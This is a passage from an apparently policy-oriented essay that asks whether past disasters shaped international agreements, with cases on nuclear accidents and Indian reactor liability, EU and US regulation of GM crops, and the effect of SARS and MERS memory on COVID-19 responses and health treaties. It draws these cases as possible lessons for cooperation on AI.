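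France's response to Chernobyl was muted and West Germany's was fierce, but both signed the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, as did the United States, China and the Soviet Union. National differences in fear had no visible effect on who signed. The convention sets up a channel for reporting incidents, which is one of the less demanding commitments, and the radiation detected at Forsmark in Sweden had just shown that a government couldn't keep a large release secret anyway. An AI incident that a US–China channel would have to cover might leave no such trace abroad.

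Countries have found it harder to agree on more demanding commitments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each country to report on its own plants and answer questions from the others, but it doesn't require them to admit inspectors. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring countries to upgrade old reactors to newer safety standards. The EU supported it, but the United States, which had about a hundred reactors, most of them old, opposed it. In February 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force. Different risk cultures could explain why Europe and the United States disagreed, but the cost of refitting so many reactors would explain the American position just as well.

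Chernobyl may have had a bigger effect through Gorbachev. He wrote twenty years later that the accident had opened his eyes like nothing else, and that a single large Soviet missile could contain the equivalent of a hundred Chernobyls. Many people have credited the accident with turning him against nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev was already seeking nuclear disarmament before the Chernobyl explosion, so the accident can't explain why he began. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. In November he and Ronald Reagan, the US president, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. On 15 January 1986, more than three months before the explosion, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, with on-site inspections where necessary. He also had other reasons to want disarmament, including a weak economy and Reagan's plan for a missile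 shield in space.

Chernobyl may at least have made arms control concessions easier to defend inside the Soviet government. In his televised speech about the accident on 14 May 1986, Gorbachev compared it to nuclear war and extended the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. The accident also showed Soviet leaders how badly the state coped with a single damaged reactor. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises on its own territory, which it had long refused. In December 1987 it signed the treaty abolishing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which included intrusive inspections. It is difficult to know what would have happened without Chernobyl. Memoirs are also poor evidence of its effect, because a memoirist may emphasize a dramatic accident over a duller cause such as a budget deficit.

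Leaders had responded to an earlier near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to transmit, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link that went into service that August. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when each wanted the other to understand what its forces were doing. The crisis had frightened both governments, and the agreement let each decide what to say and when, without giving up any weapons. It didn't require them to trust each other or share a view of risk.

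### Bhopal and India's nuclear liability law

In India, memories of a chemical disaster shaped the rules for nuclear power. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, ran the plant. Union Carbide settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million, which many survivors considered an insult. Its chairman never stood trial in India.

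India's government brought a nuclear liability bill to parliament in May 2010. It wanted foreign reactors, and foreign suppliers wanted a limit on what they might owe after an accident. In June, a court in Bhopal sentenced seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary to two years in prison, more than 25 years after the gas leak there. The public was furious, and a bill that seemed to protect foreign suppliers became very hard to defend.

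Under the usual international rules, the company that operates a reactor pays for an accident, whoever caused it. It can recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody caused the harm deliberately. Section 17(b) of India's 2010 law added another ground, letting the operator pursue a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. According to the South First opinion article *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined the left in resisting attempts to weaken the clause.

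This is better evidence than most that disasters shape policy. The timing fits, and people repeatedly brought up Bhopal in the debate. The case also shows that the memory of a disaster with one technology can affect policy on another, as it would have to with AI. But people seem to have worried less about chemicals or radiation themselves than about a foreign company causing a catastrophe and not paying for the damage.

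Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's briefing, calls the law's open-ended liability a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter India. American and French reactors were also expensive, and Westinghouse, the main American candidate, went bankrupt in 2017. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India under agreements between the two governments.

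In December 2025 parliament replaced the law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. By then the BJP was in government, and it wanted to raise nuclear capacity from under 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. It was also in difficult trade talks with the United States, which wanted more business for American companies. The new act lets private Indian companies build and run reactors, which only state bodies could do before. It also removes the operator's right to recover money from a supplier over defective equipment, according to *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill, 2025*, a summary written for an Indian research institute (Toppo, 2025). That change brings India back into line with the usual international rules.

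The Act also changes the cap on an operator's liability, which the 2010 law set at 15 billion rupees (roughly $170 million) for any reactor above a very small size. The new cap ranges from 1 billion rupees for the smallest reactors to 30 billion for the largest, and the government covers claims above it. All of these caps are far below the cost of a serious accident such as Fukushima, where compensation has run to tens of billions of dollars.

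Lawyers have described the Act's status differently. Norton Rose Fulbright says it took effect on 21 December 2025, the day the government published it. But the Parliament of India's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, 2025* (2025) leaves the starting date to a separate official notice, and different sections can start on different dates. Publication alone therefore did not bring it into force.

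In any case, private companies could not yet use it in the summer of 2026. Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026) reported in July that the government would consider private applications only after issuing detailed rules. The government published a draft in August. Under the draft, experts would review the liability caps every five years, and a foreign reactor design would need approval from the regulator in its country of origin, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026). Mehta's *US Nuclear Industry Readies Detailed Submission On India's SHANTI Rules* (2026) reported that American companies were preparing comments on licensing and liability for a 4 September deadline. If they still don't build in India once the rules are final, the price of their reactors is probably a bigger obstacle than the memory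 of Bhopal.

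## Why did Europe restrict genetically modified crops while the United States accepted them?

Many people believe that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") shaped Europe's rules for genetically modified (GM) crops, much as a gas leak shaped India's rules for reactors. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. Late that year the first American shipments of GM soybeans and maize reached Europe. Scientists had added genes to these plants so that they would survive a weedkiller or kill insects. By 1999 the EU had stopped approving new GM crops, while American farmers were growing GM soybeans on about half their soybean land.

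BSE alone does not explain the difference, despite its timing. The EU had adopted its strict GM law six years before the announcement, and Europeans were already warier than Americans in 1995.

### Product or process?

In the mid-1980s American officials disagreed about whether to regulate genetically modified products or the process of making them. Under the product-based approach, a tomato that was safe to eat would be treated the same whether a plant breeder or a genetic engineer produced it. Under the process-based approach, any use of genetic engineering would bring extra checks. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (Lynch and Vogel, 2001) reports that the White House science office, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) preferred to regulate products, while the Environmental Protection Agency leaned towards process. The White House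 convened a working group that met in private and decided existing laws were enough. In 1994 the FDA found the Flavr Savr, a GM tomato that stayed fresh for longer, as safe as an ordinary one. After that, a food didn't need a full scientific review or a label just because it was genetically modified.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had the same disagreement, but its environment department took charge of the draft and chose to regulate the process. Under the resulting law, Directive 90/220 of 1990, a company had to assess a crop's environmental risks before running a field trial. It needed further approval to sell the crop, and any member country could object. Even after approval, a country could provisionally ban a product it had good reason to think dangerous.

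Officials on both sides of the Atlantic therefore held much the same range of views, and the outcome depended partly on which department wrote the rules. Jasanoff thinks the choice of department reflected deeper national differences. British policymakers worried that nobody understood genetic engineering well enough, while Germans feared that it would give the state unregulated power to reshape nature and human identity, and wanted a law to control all of it. But American regulation of GM crops fits poorly with her view that agencies in the United States decide in the open and answer to the courts. Lynch and Vogel say that on GM crops American regulators behaved like European regulators of the 1970s, cooperating with industry and giving campaigners little access.

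In December 1996 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from a Swiss company, although France was the only government to vote for it. The Commission could do this because the other governments could have stopped it only by a unanimous vote. Consumer groups and the European Parliament protested, and France changed its position after the Greens joined its government in 1997. In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers backed a de facto moratorium. No law forbade new approvals, but enough governments refused to vote for them, and the Commission stopped overruling those governments. By then the EU had licensed nine GM crops, and the US Department of Agriculture had approved fifty.

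### Did mad cow disease turn Europeans against GM food?

BSE spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. Britain's agriculture ministry was supposed to both keep food safe and help farmers. Jasanoff notes that many people think the ministry underestimated the danger because it wanted to protect the beef industry and prevent panic. The Commission accepted British assurances, on the advice of a veterinary committee with a British chairman. Then in 1996 ministers announced ten human cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and said BSE was the likely cause. By early 2001 about 90 people had developed it, nearly all of them in Britain.

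Lynch and Vogel call it "impossible to exaggerate" how much this failure affected European attitudes to GM food. Experts had wrongly vouched for one industrial way of producing food and were now vouching for another, and neither seemed to offer shoppers any benefit. In other scandals, French officials had let haemophiliacs receive blood infected with HIV, and dioxin in food brought down Belgium's government in 1999. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%.

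Comparing countries makes BSE look less important. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from surveys that Lynch and Vogel collected, and the last comes from Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000). Each column is based on a different question, so comparing countries is safer than comparing years.

| Country | Genetic engineering is a serious health hazard, 1995 | Genetic modification is a serious risk in food, late 1990s | Opponents of GM food among the "decided public", 1999 |
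|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% | 59% |
| Austria | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% | 51% |
| Netherlands | 48% | – | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% | 53% |
| France | 38% | – | 65% |
| United States | 21% | 14% | – |

Europeans and Americans already differed over genetically modified crops in 1995. The British, who had been eating beef that might carry BSE, were among the less worried Europeans that year, and in 1999 they were exactly at the EU average. Austrians and Greeks were much more hostile, though neither country had yet found an infected cow and Britain had found well over 170,000. BSE therefore doesn't explain which Europeans were most opposed, although it may have frightened people all over Europe, since in a single market they all depended on British inspectors.

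George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, used 1999 figures from the Eurobarometer, a regular EU opinion survey, to compare opponents and supporters of GM food. He counted people as opponents if they thought it useless, risky and immoral and did not want it encouraged, and as supporters if they either saw no risk or saw a risk but accepted it. Opponents' share of this "decided public" rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

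Those figures overstate the rise in opposition, because more than half of the people in the 1999 survey fitted none of the three groups. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents of GM food rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%.

Europeans did not object to biotechnology in general. Only 6% of all respondents opposed using it to make medicines. Gaskell argued that people accept risks when they see a benefit, and the first GM foods had no obvious benefit for the people eating them.

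Gaskell and colleagues had also published a direct transatlantic comparison in *Science* in 1999, using a 1996 survey of 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries and a 1997 American survey. The Irish Times' *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* reported that Europeans were more anxious and trusted regulators less, although Americans knew less of the textbook science. Gaskell thought food scares were probably one reason. Another was that Europeans valued farmland as part of their environment, while Americans tended not to. A hostile press seems a less likely cause, because European coverage was generally favourable even as public aversion grew.

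The difference in trust between Americans and Europeans is easy to overstate. Lynch and Vogel report that 90% of Americans believed what their agriculture department said about biotechnology, while only 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators. These figures aren't directly comparable, because believing an agency's statements is different from trusting the agency. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes a very similar ranking of trusted sources in both places, with doctors and university scientists near the top and industry near the bottom.

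### Trade, campaigners and parties

Protectionism seems a weak explanation for Europe's restrictions, because European farmers gained little from them. The United States' share of Europe's maize imports did fall from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, largely because the EU had approved fewer GM varieties. But European farmers already grew enough maize for Europe and very few soybeans, so the restrictions mostly threatened to make their animal feed more expensive. France's main farmers' union wanted GM maize. Several leading developers of GM crops were European companies, including Novartis and Zeneca, and the moratorium hurt them as well as their American rivals.

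Campaigners and supermarkets did more to close the market. European retailers demanded that American exporters separate GM soybeans from ordinary ones, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes because it wanted a guarantee that they contained no GM beans. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped GM ingredients, and larger chains followed to avoid losing customers. People in Gaskell's focus groups took this as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years. In 1998 Monsanto, the American seed company, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France. During the campaign, the share of British consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44% to 51%.

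David Vogel, a political scientist, later gave more weight to party politics. Summarising his book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) in The Regulatory Review, he wrote that both American parties often supported strict safety and environmental rules until about 1990, after which Republicans turned against them but European conservatives did not. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995 and strengthened its green camp, and by 1999 Green parties were in government in France, Germany and Belgium.

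This helps to explain why the EU hardened its position when it did. It doesn't explain why the United States was permissive, because the Reagan administration had settled the American approach in the 1980s, when by Vogel's own account American rules were usually stricter than Europe's. Finland was also one of the three new "green" members, yet its public was among the most relaxed about GM food.

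Europeans were more afraid of GM food than Americans were, but the difference in policy was much bigger than the difference in fear, probably mainly because of Europe's approval system. Each new crop needed a separate approval there, and any worried government could object. In a *Time* poll of January 1999, 81% of Americans wanted compulsory labels on GM food. The EU already had them, but the United States had no compulsory national disclosure rule until 2022. By late 1999, around 60% of the food in American grocery stores came from GM crops, but only a third of Americans knew that shops sold any.

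### Is Europe more cautious in general?

Vogel believes that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. His evidence is a set of prominent cases such as GM crops, beef hormones and chemicals. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) instead drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 that they had compiled, mostly from academic research. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each sampled risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they couldn't tell.

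The average score over the whole period was almost exactly zero. Scores drifted slightly towards Europe after 1990, but even in 2004 its lead was less than 0.1. The scores, weighted by the researchers' confidence in them, moved by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. This is equivalent to three in every hundred risks switching from stricter in America to stricter in Europe.

Europe does not have stricter rules for most risks picked at random, as we would expect if Europeans had a generally cautious risk culture. This holds even though the researchers looked for the strictest European country on each risk, which made Europe more likely to appear stricter. Disputes such as the one over GM crops give a misleading impression because they become famous when the two sides disagree. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) add in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that the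 United States became more precautionary than Europe about tobacco, fine-particle pollution, terrorism and even mad cow disease.

The study scored unclear cases as ties, which pushed the average towards zero, and the researchers found no information about the rules for 12 of the risks. It also counted every risk equally, so Europe could still be stricter about the most important dangers. Still, the prediction that Europe will be cautious about AI because it was cautious about maize needs more support than the idea of a "precautionary Europe".

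### How exporters and importers agreed on a treaty

From 1996, governments negotiated a treaty on trade in living GM organisms to supplement the UN's 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The Miami Group of farm exporters (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) wanted as few restrictions as possible. Most developing countries wanted a right to refuse imports, and many had no GM laws or testing laboratories. The EU wanted the treaty to allow precaution. Talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but governments agreed on the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

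Commercial interest explains these alliances better than fear does. Australian consumers were worried enough that their government began requiring GM labels in 2001, yet Australia negotiated alongside the other exporters. China was already growing GM cotton but sided with the developing countries.

The protocol's main mechanism is advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a living GM organism for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the importing country must receive a notification describing the organism. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. Failing to respond does not count as consent. The decision must follow a risk assessment, but a country may refuse even if scientists are uncertain about the harm.

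The exporters accepted this because it doesn't apply to GM grain and beans for food, feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. A country that approves one of these crops at home has to tell the others through a shared database, and importers can apply their own laws. Shipments initially needed only a statement that they "may contain" living GM organisms. Negotiators postponed decisions on more detailed labelling and on who pays for damage. A supplementary agreement on liability followed in 2010 and took effect in 2018.

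Negotiators also disagreed about whether the protocol or the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) should prevail in a conflict. They put both positions in the preamble, which states that the protocol doesn't change countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements, but that this doesn't make it subordinate to them. Both sides could then claim success. Jasanoff quotes Madeleine Albright telling American scientists that the United States had "fought and succeeded" in basing the protocol on "good science", though the protocol also contains the precaution the EU wanted.

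More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, including Brazil, now the largest soybean exporter. Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group to have joined. The United States can't join because it never ratified the parent convention. The protocol goes further than a declaration, but most of the countries that expected to lose from it stayed out.

### The case against the EU

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the WTO. WTO rules let countries decide how much protection they want against health risks, but countries must base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment and decide on approvals without undue delay. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. It also ruled against six member countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved.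 They couldn't justify the bans by a lack of evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no reason for a ban.

The WTO panel didn't decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance. The EU asked it to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, but the panel declined because the countries bringing the complaint weren't parties to the protocol. The contradictory sentences in the protocol's preamble therefore didn't affect the ruling.

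The EU had already begun approving GM products again in 2004, under stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Canada settled its complaint in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. In 2015 the EU allowed member countries to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and most did. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mainly in Spain. But European livestock eat tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it GM, and shops don't have to label meat from animals fed on it. The ruling could require the EU to decide on applications, but it couldn't make governments accept GM crops or shoppers buy GM food.

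### Gene editing in Europe and GM maize in China

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted new rules for plants made with newer techniques, chiefly CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes two categories. The first covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators confirm that a plant meets this description, they will treat it much like an ordinary one. All other plants made with these techniques stay under an adapted version of the GM rules.

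The EU has moved partway towards judging the product, as American regulators did in the 1980s. But plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those are the two traits that made the first GM crops controversial. The new rules won't apply until two years after the regulation enters into force. Even GMWatch, a campaign group that opposes the change, says in *Review 606* that the biotechnology industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

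European fears had eased by then, but not enough to explain the reform. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which reluctance towards GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. (Gaskell's figure for 1999 was 53%, so the result depends heavily on the question asked.) A majority was still reluctant when the EU began to relax its rules. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the European Parliament, defended it on grounds of competitiveness and food security.

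China's government has gone further against public opinion. In a survey of about 2,000 Chinese consumers that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, 47% had a negative view of GM food and 12% a positive one. About 14% thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China. For two decades the government imported large amounts of GM soybeans but kept GM varieties of the main food crops out of commercial farming. It began pilot planting of GM maize and soybeans in 2021, simplified the review of gene-edited plants in 2022, and approved dozens of GM maize and soybean varieties for commercial use at the end of 2023. Chinese leaders treat the food supply as a matter of national security, and the country imports more than 80% of its soybeans.

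## Did earlier epidemics make countries readier to accept common health rules?

COVID-19 is a good test of whether remembering one disaster can prepare a country for the next, because its virus is closely related to the one that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). People did not have to transfer their fear to a different kind of hazard, such as from cattle to maize or from chemicals to reactors. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, reached 28 other countries and territories, and killed 774 of the roughly 8,000 people known to have caught it before it died out in 2003. In 2015, another coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), broke out in South Korea.

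By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea about 900. Britain, with about 30% more people than South Korea, had recorded more than 70,000. Many commentators attributed the difference to East Asian memories of SARS and MERS. That could mean that people there were still frightened of new viruses, or that their governments had passed laws and hired epidemiologists, which help even if nobody is frightened.

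### Laws written after SARS and MERS

MERS reached South Korea with one traveller and spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to say which hospitals had cases. State auditors later found that officials started their investigation late and ended it too early, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*.

South Korea then rewrote its main law on infectious disease. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* lists the main changes. Officials had to publish patients' movements and means of travel and arrange paid leave for those in isolation, and they could compel people to take tests. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* describes how the national disease agency gained staff, training in epidemiology, and new divisions for risk assessment and crisis communication. The country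 also created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. Regulators used it on 4 February 2020, when South Korea had fewer than 20 confirmed cases of COVID-19, and laboratories could soon test more than 20,000 people a day.

Taiwan also had bad memories of SARS. In April 2003 officials sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand patients and staff inside. The government later amended its disease-control law and set up a permanent command centre. On 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, where COVID-19 first spread, and quickly updated the temperature checks and border quarantine it had used against SARS, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*.

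SARS only partly explains Taiwan's readiness. Taiwan had merged its disease-control bodies into a single agency in 1999, four years before SARS, as *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster* notes. It also had political reasons to distrust reassurances from Beijing. Because China keeps it out of the World Health Organization (WHO), Taiwan could not count on others to warn it.

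These laws gave governments broad powers. South Korean officials could look up where a patient's phone had been, and the details they published sometimes let neighbours work out who was ill. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* warns that Taiwan's measures, though effective and popular, risked breaking basic principles of the rule of law. The strict rules that South Korea and Taiwan accepted were ones their governments imposed on their own people, whereas an international agreement limits the government itself. A country could easily want strict rules for its people and still refuse international limits on its government.

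### Were people in East Asia more afraid?

Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April 2020 for *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world* (2020). They combined answers to six questions, including how worried people were and how likely they thought they were to catch the virus, into one index. National averages ran from 4.78 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale. The British, whose country had no deaths from SARS, were the most concerned and the South Koreans the least, according to the University of Cambridge's *UK public most concerned about coronavirus*.

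Nationality accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers, less than the 6% in the invented example of countries A and B. Part of that 4% probably reflects the news that month, because South Korea's first wave had peaked while Britain's was climbing steeply. The respondents came from online panels and were matched to each country's population by age and sex, but they were not chosen at random.

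Dryhurst and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that SARS may have taught Asians that epidemics can be controlled, which would make them calmer. Their own results support this only loosely. In five countries, people who thought their country's measures were working saw less risk, but South Korea was not one of them. In South Korea, lower concern was associated with trust in the government.

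The survey also included some of Kahan's questions about individualism, such as whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. Across all ten countries, people who gave more individualistic answers saw less risk. These answers explained more of the variation than any other factor, but still under 5%, and only about 0.2% in South Korea. When the researchers considered only demographics and ideology, conservatives were less worried than others in Britain and the United States, but more worried in Mexico and South Korea. This roughly fits Kahan's view that a country's history determines which risks its political camps fight over.

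Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, measured attention, which is easier to track than fear. They compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories from 20 to 31 January 2020, when most of them had no COVID-19 cases. They left out mainland China, where Google is blocked. Searches for "SARS" were twice as common in places that had SARS cases in 2003 as in places that did not, and five times as common in places with SARS deaths as in places without SARS deaths.

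They also tracked how fast 142 governments acted as their own case numbers rose. The link between rising cases and school closures was about 115% stronger in countries with SARS deaths than in others, and the link between rising cases and workplace closures was about 195% stronger. In the version published in 2021, Ru and colleagues add that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing.

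The pattern also held outside Asia, but this is weak evidence because only three countries there recorded SARS deaths: Canada had more than 40, and France and South Africa had one each. A single death in 2003 seems unlikely to have shaped French policy in 2020. The search data have a weakness too, because Ru and colleagues recorded a zero for places with too few searches to measure, and many of those were presumably small or poor countries that SARS had never reached.

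A comparison inside China avoids many of these problems, because the cities shared a government, a language and a censorship system. *The impact of social ties and SARS memory on the public awareness* (Chen, Paris and Reeson, 2020) covers searches for "Wuhan" and "pneumonia" in 346 cities on Baidu, China's main search engine. In 48 cities, searches reached three times the level for "common cold" as early as 31 December. In 255 others, they did not reach that level until about 20 January, when the government confirmed that the virus passed between people. Searches rose earlier in cities that had suffered from SARS, especially if many migrants connected them to Wuhan, even after the researchers allowed for wealth and administrative rank.

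But by 10 January, when the Lunar New Year travel season began, searches had fallen close to their lowest level of the period. Memory made people in these cities quick to notice an outbreak, but without official confirmation most soon stopped searching.

### Did strict social norms save lives?

The psychologist Michele Gelfand has a broader explanation than the experience of SARS. She ranks societies from "tight", with strong social norms and little tolerance for people who break them, to "loose", and argues that societies tend to become tight after centuries of threats.

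Gelfand and her colleagues compared COVID-19 cases and deaths in 57 countries up to October 2020. Loose countries had about five times as many cases per person as tight ones and more than eight times as many deaths, after adjustments for wealth, age, population density and other factors. In the 22 countries with suitable surveys, 70% of people in tight countries were very scared of catching the virus, compared with 49% in loose ones, according to the University of Maryland's *‘Tight’ cultures had fewer cases, deaths from COVID-19, new Gelfand research shows*.

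This is hard to reconcile with Dryhurst's result, because South Korea is one of the tight countries. The two studies covered different questions and different sets of countries, so both could be right. But we can't be confident that East Asians were more afraid of COVID-19 than other people were.

A country that tests fewer people finds fewer cases, and tight countries did test less. In *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, Callaghan (2026) reports a correlation of −0.35 between tightness and tests per person. But deaths are harder to miss, and he too found fewer of them in tight countries, using December 2020 figures from 40 countries. When he replaced Gelfand's measure with another researcher's measure of looseness, based on how much people's values vary within a country, the link mostly lost statistical significance.

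Callaghan's figures also give a reason to be cautious about explaining policy with culture scores, since a researcher could reach opposite conclusions depending on the dataset. Higher scores on Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance were associated with more COVID-19 deaths (a correlation of 0.40), but higher scores on the measure from GLOBE, a later research project, were associated with fewer (−0.25).

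In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tested whether the successful countries simply had more capable governments. They compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for under-reporting, climate, wealth and the number of local bat species that carry related viruses, since earlier exposure might have left people with some immunity. Experts had scored countries' pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, with the United States highest overall on one of the main indices, but these scores were not meaningfully related to infection or death rates.

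Trust was a better predictor of infection rates. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between citizens, the world would have had 40% fewer infections, and that matching Denmark's trust in government would have prevented 13%. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, which a study like this can't establish, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. Denmark had no SARS outbreak, so past epidemics are not the only source of high trust.

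Several other countries fit the memory explanation badly. Japan had no outbreak of SARS or MERS, and New Zealand is among the looser societies in Gelfand's ranking, but both had few deaths in 2020. Canada had two waves of SARS and still responded slowly to COVID-19, as *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* points out. *COVID-19 in Canada* reports that the government had already carried out about 80% of the recommendations of its main SARS inquiry.

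Hong Kong is the most troubling case. SARS killed 299 people there, more per head than almost anywhere else, and in 2020 residents put on masks before their government told them to. Yet most people over 80 were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, and about 9,000 people died within a few months. SARS had ended without a vaccine, and people learned from it to wear masks and keep their distance. Those habits worked well until the virus became too contagious for them to contain.

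### The health regulations after SARS

SARS also changed international law. China first reported it to the WHO in February 2003, about three months after the earliest cases, and concealed many patients in Beijing until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the cover-up in April. China had no legal duty to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

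Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish it. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They cover any kind of health emergency. A government has to ask four questions about an unusual event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
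- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must always report certain diseases, including SARS, smallpox and new types of human influenza.

This is an incident channel that demands more of governments than the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. The four questions make it harder for the affected government to decide that an event is too small to report. The WHO may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to confirm them. But it can't send inspectors uninvited or punish a government that stays silent.

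The Regulations bind 196 countries, including China, the United States and many that never had a case of SARS. As with the nuclear convention, having experienced the disaster doesn't explain which countries joined. Taiwan, which had more reason than most to want such rules, couldn't join in its own right, because China claims it as a province.

### What did China have to report?

China changed its own laws after SARS. It made local leaders responsible for health emergencies and set up a system meant to release information within two hours, according to *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics*.

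That system failed in December 2019. The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website and an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for details on 1 January 2020 and received them on 3 January, although the Regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a disease resembling SARS. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The next day, the authorities ordered the team's laboratory to close.

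China's government maintains that it reported promptly and openly. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, was more critical in 2021, but it also faulted the WHO and other governments. The panel concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. It also called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited despite being warned. Faster reporting would not have helped much in countries that didn't act on the warning.

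Blame soon made cooperation harder. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. In July 2021 it rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A government has a strong motive to prevent an investigation if it expects demands for compensation to follow, however much it fears the next pandemic.

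Countries can also suffer for reporting outbreaks honestly. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days the United States, Britain and the EU had restricted travel from southern Africa. The Regulations are supposed to protect countries from needless restrictions like these, but that protection depends on other governments' restraint.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

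COVID-19 hit nearly every country, so if any disaster could make countries willing to act together, it should have. On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it and none against, but 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia, Israel and Iran.

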